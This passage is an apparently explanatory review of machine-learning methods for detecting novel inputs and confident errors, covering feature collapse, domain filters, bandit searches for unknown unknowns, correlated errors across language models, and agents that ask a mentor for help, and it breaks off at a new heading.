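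*Training, Architecture, and Prior for Deterministic Uncertainty Methods* (Charpentier, Zhang and Günnemann, 2023) compares three versions of both DUE and a second method: one with no constraint, one with residual connections alone, and one with the full constraint. The residual connections accounted for most of the reduction in feature collapse. The full constraint improved detection on simple tasks, such as handwritten digits and CIFAR-10, but made no significant difference on CIFAR-100 or on medical images of tissue.

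However, networks with the full constraint did worse on familiar categories whose appearance had changed. For instance, after training on ordinary digits, a network that had to represent colour was less accurate on coloured digits. Charpentier and colleagues suggest that features irrelevant to the task can introduce misleading correlations.

Pretraining helped more. On CIFAR-100, pretraining DUE on ImageNet raised its average detection score from 80 to 90 out of 100 and its accuracy from 72% to 82%. Some of that gain may come from overlap between ImageNet and the test pictures, a problem that also affected Li and colleagues' comparison of image networks.

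If these methods work because they preserve distance, a stronger constraint should produce better uncertainty estimates. Postels, Segu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Practicality of Deterministic Epistemic Uncertainty*, varied the constraint's strength in three distance-preserving methods, tested them on digits rotated by up to 180 degrees, and found no clear improvement. The only method that did improve instead requires the network to reconstruct its input from its features. Charpentier and colleagues found that reconstruction did not prevent collapse, so it isn't an obvious replacement. However, Postels and colleagues tested whether uncertainty predicts mistakes on altered digits, whereas Charpentier and colleagues tested whether new inputs stand out.

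An agent needs to detect its own likely mistakes as well as unusual surroundings. In another of their tests, Postels and colleagues trained networks to label every pixel of a scene in a driving simulator at midday, then lowered the sun and added rain. DDU's uncertainty separated wrongly labelled pixels from correctly labelled ones with an AUROC of 0.467, slightly worse than guessing. Softmax uncertainty reached 0.854 and SNGP 0.853. Dusk probably makes the features of many pixels unusual, including those that the network still labels correctly. DDU's density score was meant to detect new inputs, not to predict errors, but a car that relied on it at dusk would be poor at identifying which parts of the scene it had misread.

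### Distance in pixels and difference in meaning

Postels and colleagues suspect that the problem is the measure of distance, because distance between pixel values means little for images. Suppose a picture of a street has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, all between 0 and 1. Brightening the whole picture by 0.1 moves it a distance of 0.1 × √3072, or about 5.5. Changing every value in a 4 × 4 patch by 0.5, enough to turn a distant traffic light from green to red, moves it 0.5 × √48, or about 3.5. By this measure, the slight brightening is a bigger change than the red light, even though the red light means the driver has to stop.

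A network can satisfy the constraint without keeping that ranking. With K_L at 0.5 and K_U at 1.5, the features could move by anything from 2.8 to 8.3 for the brighter picture and from 1.7 to 5.2 for the changed light, so training could make the light count for more than the brightness. The constraint is a real advantage, because an unconstrained network could erase the change of light altogether. But if no label in training depends on the light, nothing favors the better ranking, and a novelty score might respond to the brightness and miss the light.

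Van Amersfoort and colleagues use a deep network to compute features because, as they observe, distances between raw images are less meaningful. But the constraint ties those features back to the distances they were meant to improve on. Some changes also don't alter the input. When the one-way street reverses direction overnight, a car halfway along it gets the same picture as before, so the distance between the two inputs is zero and the inequality requires their features to be the same.

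### Checking the domain separately

A network can learn to keep differences that its task ignores by training on a much wider range of images, without needing a distance in pixels. In their work on domain feature collapse, Yang and colleagues used DinoV2, an image network pretrained on a very broad collection, to check whether an input was the right kind of image before a narrower network classified it.

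Their detector works in two stages. The first measures how far an image's DinoV2 features are from those of its nearest neighbours in the training set, and rejects the image as out of domain if the distance exceeds a threshold that 99% of the training images pass. Images that pass go to a second detector, which looks for new classes using the features of a network trained on the task. With satellite pictures, for example, the first stage should reject a handwritten digit, and the second should flag a forest as a new class if the task network has learned only classes such as "residential" and "industrial".

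The method uses two networks because pretrained features are excellent for recognising the wrong kind of image but poor for recognising new classes within the right kind. The table gives the FPR@95 (lower is better), averaged over ten datasets, for a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on each task.

| Detector | Images from other domains | New classes in the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Pretrained features only, nearest neighbours | 0.9% | 79.7% |
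| Task features only, nearest neighbours | 25.8% | 64.4% |
| Domain filter, then nearest neighbours | 2.5% | 64.3% |
| Task features only, Mahalanobis distance | 16.2% | 59.9% |
| Domain filter, then Mahalanobis distance | 11.8% | 60.0% |

The filter removed most of the errors on other domains when the second stage used nearest neighbours, and fewer when it used Mahalanobis distance. It hardly changed the results for new classes, which pass the first stage because they are the right kind of image. Yang and colleagues say that one representation can't be best for both jobs. An engineer could join the two lists of features into one, but a single score would then have to weigh them against each other, and the researchers expect that each network's weakness would reduce the benefit of the other's strength.

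Fine-tuning the pretrained network on the task, instead of keeping a separate copy unchanged, loses much of the benefit. With DinoV2's original features, 0.9% of images from other domains went undetected. After the network was fine-tuned on a single domain, 25.4% went undetected using a nearest-neighbour score on its features. This is some of the clearest evidence that training on a narrow task removes useful differences, because the network represented them before fine-tuning.

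The filter might succeed only because DinoV2's pretraining included pictures like the "new" ones. To address this, Yang and colleagues trained a network on slides of colon tissue and tested it with chest X-rays, treating both as domains that DinoV2 had not seen. DinoV2's features missed 0.1% of the X-rays, while a novelty score called ReAct, applied to the colon-tissue network, missed 41%. Yang and colleagues present this as proof that current detectors fail even on related domains. But the same network's plain softmax confidence missed only 3.3%, so the choice of score made a large difference on this test.

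The filter rejects about 1% of ordinary inputs by design. It also depends on a training set with few outliers. Yang and colleagues left a collection of rock photographs out of their averages because it contained outliers such as a marble countertop. To accept 99% of such varied pictures, the filter needed a very loose threshold, and with nearest neighbours as the second stage, the detector missed 52.5% of images from other domains. Lowering the acceptance rate to 98% cut the miss rate to 27.9%.

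### Using what the classifier ignores

New classes within a domain remain the harder problem. Sometimes the task network's features do record what is new, but its last layer gives those features weights near zero, so they barely affect the weighted sum that gives a category's logit. Rabinowitz, Cruz and colleagues (2025) argue in *COSTARR* that these small weights explain Dietterich and Guyer's finding that the largest logit responds mostly to the absence of familiar features. Small weights help to separate the known categories, but they also hide unusual values that could reveal an unknown one.

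Suppose a network has two features, and the weights for "dog" are 2 and 0.01. A typical dog has features (4, 1) and a logit of 8.01. A new animal with features (4, 9) has a logit of 8.09, so it scores slightly higher as a dog than the typical dog does. Its second feature is nine times the usual value, but the weight on that feature is so small that the logit barely changes.

COSTARR puts the features and the weighted features into one long list and compares this list with the average list for the predicted category. It measures the angle between the two and multiplies the result by the rescaled logit:

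score = logit (rescaled to between 0 and 1) × ½(1 + cosine of the angle).

In the example, the weighted features are (8, 0.01) for the dog and (8, 0.09) for the new animal, and the cosine between them is practically 1. Including the original features lowers it to 0.78. Similarly, for one ImageNet category, the average logit was 8.96 for known images and 8.14 for the unknown images that the network most confidently placed there. The average COSTARR scores were further apart, at 0.65 and 0.37.

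Rabinowitz and colleagues tested COSTARR on five image networks. They measured overall accuracy on new objects chosen to avoid overlap with ImageNet, using a threshold fixed in advance on other images. With ResNet-50, COSTARR scored 0.693 and softmax confidence scored 0.675. With Hiera-H, a much newer network, they scored 0.788 and 0.744. These are useful gains for a method that requires no retraining.

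The evidence that both kinds of features are necessary is weaker. In a separate test on the same objects with Hiera-H, a version that used only the original features scored 0.809 and the full method scored 0.812. Restoring the original features mattered far more for ResNet-50, where the weighted features alone scored 0.365 and the full method scored 0.699. COSTARR can recover only what reaches the last layer, so it would not have helped much with the dogs and cats in Li and colleagues' work, whose features almost entirely overlapped.

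#### Measuring what the features leave unexplained

If the features have lost a difference, a detector has to look for it earlier in the network or in the input. Sivaprasad and Fritz (2023), in *Don't Miss Out on Novelty*, do this with a B-cos network, whose whole computation for a given input reduces to a single linear operation. Training encourages the weights of this operation to line up with the parts of the input that produce the output. They treat the part of the input that doesn't line up as unexplained, and add a score for it to an ordinary familiarity score:

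A(x) = F(x) + w · G(x), where G(x) = 1 − cosine of the angle between the input and its explanation.

F is the distance to the two nearest training examples in the representation, and w sets the balance between F and G. For example, if rockets are the only familiar category, an airplane may have features similar to a rocket's and therefore a low F. G can still be high if the network leaves much of the airplane unexplained.

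The combined score averaged an AUROC of 0.953 across eight benchmarks, compared with 0.938 for the next best method, and it missed up to 40% fewer anomalies on difficult benchmarks. It did less well on defects in manufactured goods, where its AUROC was 0.893, compared with 0.991 for a method specialised for such defects.

However, every picture contains details left unexplained by a network, such as the leaves on a tree, and most of them don't matter. Sivaprasad and Fritz therefore had to decide where to measure the unexplained part. They used the input for small defects, a middle layer for objects very unlike the familiar ones, and the last layers for objects similar to them. This choice requires some idea of what kind of novelty to expect.

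#### Do tighter clusters help?

Engineers sometimes use CenterLoss, a penalty that pulls the features of each training image towards the centre of its category. Ray (2026), in *Don't Collapse Your Features*, found that it made new inputs harder to detect. For a network trained on CIFAR-10, average AUROC fell from 0.948 to 0.937 when the penalty was added, although accuracy on familiar images improved slightly. Ray suggests that overly tight clusters reduce the margins between categories and distort the pattern of variation that Mahalanobis distance depends on.

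The result is suggestive at most, because it comes from one training run of each kind, and the gap of about 0.012 isn't much larger than the standard deviation of 0.0085 across five runs with the penalty. It also seems to conflict with Harun and colleagues' finding that layers with tighter clusters were better at detecting new categories. Both findings could be right, because Harun and colleagues compared layers and Ray compared ways of training. The empty space between tight clusters helps only if new inputs land there. If the penalty also draws a new animal towards the centre for "dog", that animal would be harder to detect.

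Ray's best version also used features from an earlier layer, which records more texture. Of the four versions compared, the one that used only late-layer features had the lowest AUROC, 0.927. This result also comes from a single run, but it fits the idea that earlier layers keep differences that later ones drop.

### Differences that no one listed

All these methods require a choice about where to look, and designers can't list every difference that will matter. Even a fairly simple task involves several kinds of difference. Tematelewo (2024), in *Integrated Novelty Detection Systems*, built a test from photographs from 225 motion-triggered cameras in Serengeti National Park. It included five kinds of novelty: new species, new behaviours, new combinations of known species, new combinations of known behaviours, and new conditions such as night or fog.

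The only new thing in a picture of a zebra and a giraffe may be that they are together. Ecologists care about such pictures because they help to show which species tolerate each other. A detector that examines each animal separately would find two familiar animals. Fog changes the whole picture but leaves the species the same. A distance measure that gives fog little weight could work well for identifying animals but be useless for detecting a fogged lens.

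Broad pretraining is the best reply to this objection, because it preserves many differences that no one has listed. DinoV2 could distinguish an X-ray from a tissue slide without Yang and colleagues specifying how they differ. Li and colleagues also found that larger networks with more varied training detect more new categories. So an agent's designers have good reason to keep a frozen, broadly trained network alongside the one they train for the task.

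But keeping more differences can make each one harder to notice. Sivaprasad and Fritz cite earlier work by Tal Reiss and colleagues that found a trade-off between how much a representation can express and how sensitive it is to anomalies. To see one way this can happen, suppose familiar inputs vary independently in each feature with a standard deviation of 1, and a new input is ordinary except that one feature is 5 away from its average. With 10 features, the squared distance from the average familiar input is normally about 10, give or take 4.5, and the new input adds about 25, which is easy to detect. With 1,000 features, the squared distance is normally about 1,000, give or take 45, so an extra 25 is within the ordinary variation.

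With broad pretraining, designers don't have to list every difference that a network should keep, but a detector still has to use the differences that matter for the task. Training on the task helps to identify these, but only for the known classes. In Yang and colleagues' experiments, this training reduced the share of new classes that a nearest-neighbour detector accepted as familiar from about 80% to 64%.

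## How can people find confident errors that the model cannot flag?

The detectors that Yang and colleagues tested accepted most new classes as familiar, even with a broadly pretrained filter. A better score won't find all of these classes, because the features don't capture some differences. Disturbing the model may not help either. *Stable Miscalibration in Large Language Models* (Okutomi, 2026) measured how far small changes move a language model's internal state and found that overconfident errors were not clearly more sensitive to these changes than confident correct answers.

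People therefore have to search for these errors using a distinction that the model lacks or does not use. That distinction can come from a person who knows dogs, a second model with different features, or a record of what happened later.

Confident errors are often easiest to find in a record of outcomes, but many tasks don't produce one. Attenberg and colleagues contrast credit-card fraud, which customers eventually report, with a hateful web page labelled "harmless", which usually no one reports. The record can also arrive too late. Galici, Käser and colleagues (2023), in *Do Not Trust a Model Because It is Confident*, imagine a model that predicts who will pass a mathematics course from how students use its online videos. Most past students already knew the material, so the model learned that little time spent on videos predicts success. If a struggling student also watches little, the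 model confidently predicts a pass, no teacher steps in, and the error is discovered only when the student fails the exam.

### Paying people to beat the machine

Checking random outputs is slow when the errors that matter are rare. Suppose 0.1% of web pages contain hate speech, and a classifier correctly labels 95% of hateful pages and 95% of harmless ones. Reviewers who read 20,000 random pages would see about 20 hateful ones, and the classifier would have missed only about one of those. They would also see about 1,000 harmless pages wrongly labelled hateful.

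Attenberg and colleagues built a system called Beat the Machine, which pays people to look for the missed pages. Workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk submitted web addresses that they expected a classifier to get wrong, and separate judges decided what each page contained. A worker earned a cent for the basic task and up to 50 cents for a page the classifier got wrong. The bonus was larger when the classifier was more confident in its wrong answer.

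Earlier designs had failed. In the first, workers waited minutes or hours for the judges and couldn't tell whether they were doing well. When the researchers displayed the classifier's answer immediately, workers mostly submitted harmless pages that the classifier labeled hateful, because these are much easier to find. Some submitted random pages and insisted that the classifier was wrong. The final version split the work into two tasks, one of which accepted only offensive pages that the classifier would label harmless.

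The researchers compared the submitted pages with a random sample spread evenly over all levels of confidence, which finds more errors than a plain random sample. For hate speech, the classifier was wrong on 27% of the submitted pages and 9% of the sampled pages. For adult content, it was wrong on 25% and 16%. In a quarter of the errors that workers found, the classifier had been 100% confident that the page was harmless, whereas in most errors from the random samples it had come close to the right decision.

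These percentages probably overstate how well the method works. Workers saw the classifier's answer before they submitted a page, so they could drop pages it had classified correctly. Time spent per error would be a fairer comparison.

A new model trained only on the pages that workers had found learned to tell the offensive ones from the harmless ones, which would have been hard if the errors had nothing in common. That model did poorly on the errors from the random sample, and a model trained on those errors did poorly on the workers' pages, so the two methods had found different kinds of error.

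However, people can search only for errors that occur to them. *A Hybrid Approach to Identifying Unknown Unknowns of Predictive Models* helps by deriving simple rules that approximate how a model reaches its confident predictions, then asking workers for examples that contradict a rule. For instance, the rule "if the animal is white, it is a cat" can prompt a worker to think of a white dog.

### Searching where errors have already turned up

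Lakkaraju and colleagues' method requires less work from people because an algorithm chooses the items and a person, whom they call the oracle, only supplies the correct labels. The algorithm searches items that the model has confidently placed in one important category, and it needs no access to the model's workings or training data.

The algorithm first sorts these items into groups with similar features and similar confidence. It then treats the groups like slot machines with unknown payouts, a setting that mathematicians call a multi-armed bandit. Each query draws a random item from one group and pays 1 if the item is a confident error, less a small cost for the label. At every step, the algorithm picks the group i with the highest value of

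ū(i) + √(2 log N / N(i)).

Here ū(i) is the group's average reward so far, N(i) is the number of queries it has received, and N is the total for all groups. The second term is a bonus that is larger for groups with fewer queries. After 100 queries, the bonus is about 1.5 for a group with four queries and 0.4 for a group with 50, so the algorithm returns to a rarely queried group even if it has found no errors there yet. Each query also removes an item from its group, so the algorithm gives older results less weight as the group shrinks.

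The researchers tested the method on four collections:

| Collection | Items | Why the model made confident errors |
|---|---|---|
| Snippets of film reviews, positive or negative | 10,000 | Training left out some groups of negative snippets |
| Snippets about films, subjective or objective | 10,000 | Training left out some groups of snippets |
| Amazon reviews, positive or negative | 50,000 | The model learned from reviews of electronics and then judged reviews of books |
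| Photographs of cats and dogs | 25,000 | Training included only black dogs and no black cats |

The grouping concentrated the errors in some groups. Entropy, which measures how evenly the errors were spread over the groups, was 32% to 37% lower than with random groups of the same sizes. The bandit algorithm lost less reward than the alternatives on three collections and was a close second on the Amazon reviews. The full method also did better than checking random items, the least confident predictions, or the items farthest from the training data. With the photographs, the algorithm repeatedly checked images from a group of brown dogs and checked every image in a small group of white chihuahuas. It less often checked white cats, which the model had learned to recognise.

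The test was fairly generous to the method. Predictions counted as confident if their confidence was above 0.65, and the oracle labelled 20% of the items searched. The method assumes that errors cluster and that the available features can describe the clusters; otherwise it does no better than blind search. In three of the four collections, the researchers had created the errors by removing whole groups from the training data, which makes clusters likely.

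*Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base* (2025) applies a similar strategy to language models. Testing a model on every paragraph of a huge knowledge base would cost too much, so the paper's algorithm tests the model with questions about one batch of paragraphs, then about paragraphs similar to those where it made errors, and continues until the budget runs out.

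### Agents trained in an incomplete simulator

A simulator can omit a feature of the world. *Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car trained in a simulator without emergency vehicles. On a real road, the car's representation is the same whether or not an ambulance is behind it. The car therefore confidently drives on when it should pull over, and more practice in the simulator can't fix this.

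A simulator state is a blind spot if the agent's action there is unacceptable in at least one real situation that looks the same to the agent. One bad outcome therefore proves that a state is a blind spot, but no number of good outcomes proves that it is safe. For example, if one in 50 large vehicles is an ambulance, the car has a two-in-three chance of meeting 20 large vehicles in a row with no ambulance.

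The researchers compared two ways for an expert to reveal blind spots. In a demonstration, the expert performs the task and the agent notes where it would have acted differently. In a correction, the agent performs the task and the expert stops it when it does something unacceptable. This feedback can give the same state conflicting labels, so the method combines them and then trains a classifier to predict which other states are blind spots. When the classifier predicts one, the agent asks the expert what to do.

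The "expert" in the tests was a program that had learned the full version of each of two simple video games; no people took part. In one game, FlappyBird, the agent steers a bird between pipes. Its training rewarded flying high, but in the test version some pipes were copper, and flying high near those was dangerous, though the agent couldn't detect what a pipe was made of. The table gives results with a lenient expert, which objected only to serious mistakes.

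| When the agent asks for help | Reward | Share of steps on which it asks |
|---|---|---|
| Never | −316 | 0% |
| At blind spots learned from demonstrations, with every difference from the expert treated as a possible error | −186 | 23% |
| At blind spots learned from demonstrations, after the expert has cleared the harmless differences | −373 | 5% |
| At blind spots learned from corrections | −125 | 14% |
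| Always | 13 | 100% |

When the expert cleared the harmless differences, the agent did worse than if it had never asked. The expert flew low near copper pipes, so the demonstrations included no dangerously high flight. Once the expert cleared the early differences, the agent stopped asking, flew high, and reached states that no demonstration had covered. Corrections worked better because they came from the agent's own path.

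But in the real world, someone has to let the agent approach danger and then stop it in time. The operator in Tempe looked up only about a second before impact. Even with corrections, the agent did far worse than one that always asked.

The classifier can generalize only if blind spots correlate with features the agent has. For example, a car that learns that ambulances tend to be large still can't tell an ambulance from a delivery van, so it would have to ask about both.

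### What a guarantee requires

People cannot tell from any of these searches what share of the new cases it has missed. *PAC Guarantees and Effective Algorithms for Detecting Novel Categories* (Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues, 2022) offers a guarantee about that share. Its example is a classifier that identifies insects in freshwater samples, where some of the insects belong to species the classifier has never learned.

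The method needs two collections, a clean one with only known species and an unlabelled one in which a share α of the insects is new. It also needs a novelty score. Let F₀(t), Fₐ(t) and Fₘ(t) be the shares of known, new and mixed insects that score at most t. Because the mixed collection contains both kinds,

Fₘ(t) = (1 − α)F₀(t) + αFₐ(t), so Fₐ(t) = [Fₘ(t) − (1 − α)F₀(t)] / α.

The second equation gives the distribution of the new insects' scores without any labels for them. Suppose 10% of the mixed insects are new, and that 90% of the clean collection and 81.5% of the mixed one score below 7. Then Fₐ(7) = (0.815 − 0.9 × 0.9)/0.1 = 0.05, so an alarm set at 7 catches 95% of the new insects and goes off for 10% of the known ones.

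With finite collections, these shares are only estimates. If we aim to miss a share q of new cases, we can be sure with probability 1 − δ of missing at most q + ε if each collection has more than

n = ½ ln(2 / (1 − √(1 − δ))) × (1/ε)² × ((2 − α)/α)²

examples. With δ and ε both at 0.05, that is about 315,000 examples when 10% of cases are new and 35 million when 1% are. Far fewer often suffice in practice. In the artificial data of an earlier version, Liu, Garrepalli and colleagues (2018), in *Open Category Detection with PAC Guarantees*, used 10,000 examples per collection and aimed to catch 98% of new cases. They caught 97.5% on average when 10% of cases were new, and 93.2% when 1% were.

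The guarantee holds no matter how poor the novelty score is, but a poor score makes the alarm useless. If new and known insects have the same distribution of scores, an alarm that catches 95% of the new ones will also flag 95% of the known ones. In tests on six standard collections, the alarm flagged between 0.06% and 85% of familiar items.

Someone must also know α, or at least an upper limit for it. Too high a limit is safe but causes more false alarms; overestimating α by at most one percentage point raised their rate by up to 25 points. α can't be determined from the scores alone, because if some of the new insects score just like known ones, any larger share fits the scores equally well. Methods that estimate α from the data usually choose the smallest share that fits, so they count new cases with familiar scores as familiar. Those cases matter most here, so a scientist may have to examine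 a sample of the insects.

The guarantee also assumes that future new cases come from the same source as those in the mixed collection. That may be reasonable for insects in a river, but it doesn't hold when an agent meets a kind of situation that has never occurred before or when an attacker chooses the new cases.

### Language models as finders

Language models can do some of the work of finding errors. In *Illuminating Blind Spots of Language Models with Targeted Agent-in-the-Loop Synthetic Data*, Lippmann, Spaan and Yang (2024) had people or GPT-3.5 explain the confident errors of smaller language models, guess at related errors no one had seen, and write new training examples. Retraining on GPT-3.5's examples reduced confident errors by 22% on average, compared with 16% for people's examples. People did better on some tasks familiar to them.

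*Self-Correction Bench* (2025) reports that language models often leave an error uncorrected in their own output but correct the same error when it comes from someone else. Forcing a model to write a phrase that signals a correction closed most of that gap. A separate, simpler program can also catch a model's errors. In *LLM Reasoning Predicts When Models Are Right* (2026), a classifier that read only the models' written reasoning detected many of their mistakes in labelling classroom conversations. It worked better on GPT-5 and o3 than on Claude 4.5 Sonnet.

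#### Do the finder and the model share blind spots?

GPT-3.5 was stronger than the models whose errors it explained. The strongest models have no stronger model to explain theirs, and a checker of similar ability may make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they chose randomly among the wrong options. Shared defects don't explain all of this agreement, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. But more accurate models chose the same wrong answers more often, even when the models came from different companies.

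A vote among models doesn't solve the problem. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, compared with 90.5% for the best single model.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, work out how much a second model can miss. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation ρ, the share of false claims that both accept is

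p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

Suppose one model accepts 100 of 1,000 false claims and its checker accepts 50. If their errors are independent, both accept about 5 of the same claims. If their errors have a correlation of 0.3, both accept about 25 of the same claims, or half of the checker's 50.

Choosing a checker from another family of models does little, on average, to avoid this. The researchers tested 15 models, using simple classifiers that read each model's judgement of a claim from its internal state. Pairs from different families had less correlated errors than pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36), but both models in a pair accepted 8.9% of false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With a second type of classifier, pairs from different families did slightly worse. The share of false claims that both models accepted ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual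 pairs, so a checker's family is a poor guide to which errors it will catch.

People can find some shared errors without labels by checking for contradictions. If two models both accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two" and "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two", both must be wrong about one of the claims. But if both accept the false claim and reject the true one, the check finds no contradiction. Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector on labelled examples of shared errors. It did worse on new kinds of claim, with an AUROC of only about 0.65, compared with 0.82 on familiar kinds.

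People can find errors that several models share by comparing the models' answers with known outcomes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions whose answers later became known, and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors. These correlations overstate how much the models share a bias, because an unlikely event makes even independent forecasters wrong in the same direction. The paper suggests overlapping training data as one cause of the agreement.

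Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that the expert who corrects an agent could also be another machine with different sensors. Lidar measures shape but not colour, and a camera records colour but not depth, so each can detect differences that the other cannot.

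## What happens to an agent that asks for help only when a situation looks unfamiliar?

An agent can also ask an adviser what to do whenever a situation looks unfamiliar. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) proved that an agent that does this can learn to do nearly as well as its adviser, even if a single error can be irreparable. But the proof assumes that the agent can tell which situations are unfamiliar.

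Most learning algorithms with comparable guarantees try every kind of behaviour and keep what works. Plaut and colleagues consider this unsuitable for surgical robots and self-driving cars, because a car can't make up for a crash by driving well afterwards. They describe an agent with two actions, one leading to high reward forever and the other to low. Without further information, the agent can find out which is which only by trying one, and it may then be stuck with low reward. Their own agent can therefore ask a mentor (a person or system) what the mentor would do in the current state. The agent never observes its rewards, so it learns only from the mentor's answers.

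### When the agent asks

A state is a list of n numbers that describes the agent's situation. At each step, the algorithm does the following:

1. It computes a default action, the one that an ordinary learning algorithm would choose given the mentor's past answers.
2. It looks through a store of earlier states in which it asked for help, considers only those where the mentor advised this same action, and finds the nearest one to the current state.
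3. If the distance to that state is greater than a threshold ε, it asks the mentor, follows the advice, and adds the state and the advice to the store.
4. Otherwise, it takes the default action.

This is safe only if advice from one state also works in states close to it. Let π(s) be the mentor's action in state s, and let μ(s, a) be the probability that action a avoids catastrophe there. Plaut and colleagues assume that for some fixed number L and any two states s and s′,

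|μ(s, π(s)) − μ(s, π(s′))| ≤ L · distance(s, s′).

Under local generalization, if an agent in state s follows advice borrowed from another state s′ instead of the right advice for s, the chance of catastrophe rises by at most L times the distance between the two states. If L is 2 and the states are 0.01 apart, borrowing the advice raises that chance by at most two percentage points.

The proof limits the number of mistakes and the harm from each one. The default algorithm keeps the agent from departing often from what the mentor would do, and local generalization limits the harm from a departure in a familiar-looking state to at most Lε. For a run of T steps, Plaut and colleagues set ε to T^(−1/(n+1)), so the agent's total risk of catastrophe beyond the mentor's approaches zero as T grows. Regret, the gap between the mentor's total reward and the agent's, grows roughly in proportion to T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)),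 as does the number of questions. Both grow more slowly than T, so the average regret per step and the share of steps with a question also approach zero. As far as Plaut and colleagues know, no one had proved this before for an agent with infinitely many possible states and irreversible errors.

The proof also assumes that the agent observes the full state and that the mentor's policy, which assigns an action to each state, belongs to a known class of policies simple enough to learn.

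The guarantee becomes much weaker as n grows. Besides asking in unfamiliar states, the default algorithm asks at random, with probability T^(−1/(2n+2)) at each step. The formulas give these values:

| Numbers in the state (n) | ε for a million steps | Random questions, share of a million steps | Length of run needed for a 10% share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 10% | 10⁶ steps |
| 5 | 0.1 | 32% | 10¹² steps |
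| 10 | 0.28 | 53% | 10²² steps |
| 640 | 0.98 | 99% | 10¹²⁸² steps |

The last row uses the number of features in the image network that van Amersfoort and colleagues built for DUE. An agent with that many features would ask for help at almost every step for longer than anyone could run it. This gives designers a strong reason to describe states with only a few numbers, but a shorter description is more likely to leave out what is new about a situation.

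### When the new state has an old description

Suppose a car's mentor advised it to keep driving in state s′, where an object stood beside the lane. The car then meets a new state s*, where a person is walking into the road. The mentor would brake in s*, which avoids catastrophe with probability 0.999, while driving on avoids it with probability 0.2. But the car's network was never trained to tell the two states apart, and it represents both with the same list of numbers.

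The default action is to keep driving. The nearest stored state with that advice is s′, at a distance of 0. Since 0 is below any positive threshold, the car keeps driving without asking for help, with an 80% chance of catastrophe.

For these two states, local generalization requires

0.999 − 0.2 = 0.799 ≤ L · 0 = 0,

which is false for every finite L. The theorem is still correct, because it covers only cases that satisfy its assumption, and this isn't one of them. A smaller ε wouldn't help either.

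The assumption about the mentor's policy also fails, because a policy gives only one action for each list of numbers, and the mentor, who can see the road, gives two different actions for the same list.

If the two descriptions differ slightly, the theorem applies again but may not help in time. At a distance of 0.001, L has to be at least 799. With ε at 0.01, the limit on the loss from a mistake is 799 × 0.01, or about 8, which is useless because the loss is a probability and can't exceed 1. The car would ask about s* only if ε were below 0.001. In two dimensions, the formula sets ε that low only for runs of more than a billion steps.

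### Why random questions don't prevent the first catastrophe

With two dimensions and a million steps, the car asks a random question on about 10% of steps, including steps that look familiar. One of these questions could reveal the error, but the default algorithm uses them only to learn the mentor's policy. In a familiar-looking state, the car acts without waiting for the answer, so if it asks in s* and the mentor says "brake", it still drives on.

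To benefit from the answer, the car has to survive the step on which it asks. Each time it meets s*, it has a 20% chance of surviving and a 10% chance of asking. If the default action stays the same until an answer arrives, the chance p that the car gets an answer and survives to use it satisfies

p = 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × p,

so p is about 2.4%. In the other 97.6% of cases, a catastrophe comes first. A designer could change the algorithm so that the car follows the mentor's advice whenever it asks, but this would raise the figure only to about 12%. In the original proof, ignoring the answer does little harm, because local generalization already makes mistakes in familiar-looking states cheap.

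Even if the car survives, one answer doesn't solve the problem. The algorithm doesn't store answers to random questions, but uses them only to update the default algorithm's estimate of the mentor's policy. Suppose these answers eventually change the default action to "brake". If no stored state with that advice is nearby, the car asks, and it adds "brake" to the store at the same point as "drive". From then on, it treats either action as familiar there. Conflicting advice at one point is clear evidence that the description has lost information. A designer could make the agent ask whenever it finds such a conflict, but this would help only after the first conflicting answer.

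### Does it help that a better description exists?

Plaut and colleagues discuss a milder version of this objection. A 3 mm spot and a 3.1 mm spot on an X-ray usually indicate a similar risk of cancer. If the risk rose abruptly above 3 mm, a description that records size as a single number might violate local generalization. They reply that a more nuanced description would place the two spots far apart, because spots with such different risks are not really similar. The agent needs only a nearest-neighbour oracle, a procedure that returns the distance from the current state to the nearest relevant earlier one, and doesn't have to know this description or the value of L. Plaut, Zhu and Russell had already argued in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024) that it is enough for some suitable description to exist.

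A suitable description usually exists. For the X-rays, one could add a second number that is 0 for spots up to 3 mm and 100 for larger ones. But only someone who already knew about the jump in risk would think to add it, so an oracle that returns distances in this description must contain the same knowledge. If the oracle is a trained network, it returns distances between its own features, even when a better description exists.

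Plaut and colleagues acknowledge much of this. They compare their need for perfect distances to needing a perfect out-of-distribution detector, which they call "a major open problem", and they suggest that future work use a more realistic model of detection.

They have good reason to keep the assumption, because they also proved the task is impossible without it. In the 2024 paper, the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and the mentor takes one action inside a certain interval and another everywhere else. Any departure from the mentor's choice is fatal. The proof divides the range into many equal sections and makes one of them the special interval. There are many more sections than questions, so the agent probably never asks about the special one. There are also many more inputs than sections, so some inputs almost certainly land there.

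Suppose an agent receives a million inputs and can ask 1,000 questions. The construction uses about 31,600 sections, so the questions cover at most 3% of them, while about 32 inputs land in the special section. If that section is chosen at random, the agent has about a 97% chance of making a fatal mistake, although the mentor never makes one. The problem is hard even though the mentor's rule is very simple, because an answer about one section gives no information about the others.

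The same paper proves that even when advice about one state also applies to nearby states (local generalization), an agent that asks for help on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case if the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated.

### An agent that asked after passing the coin

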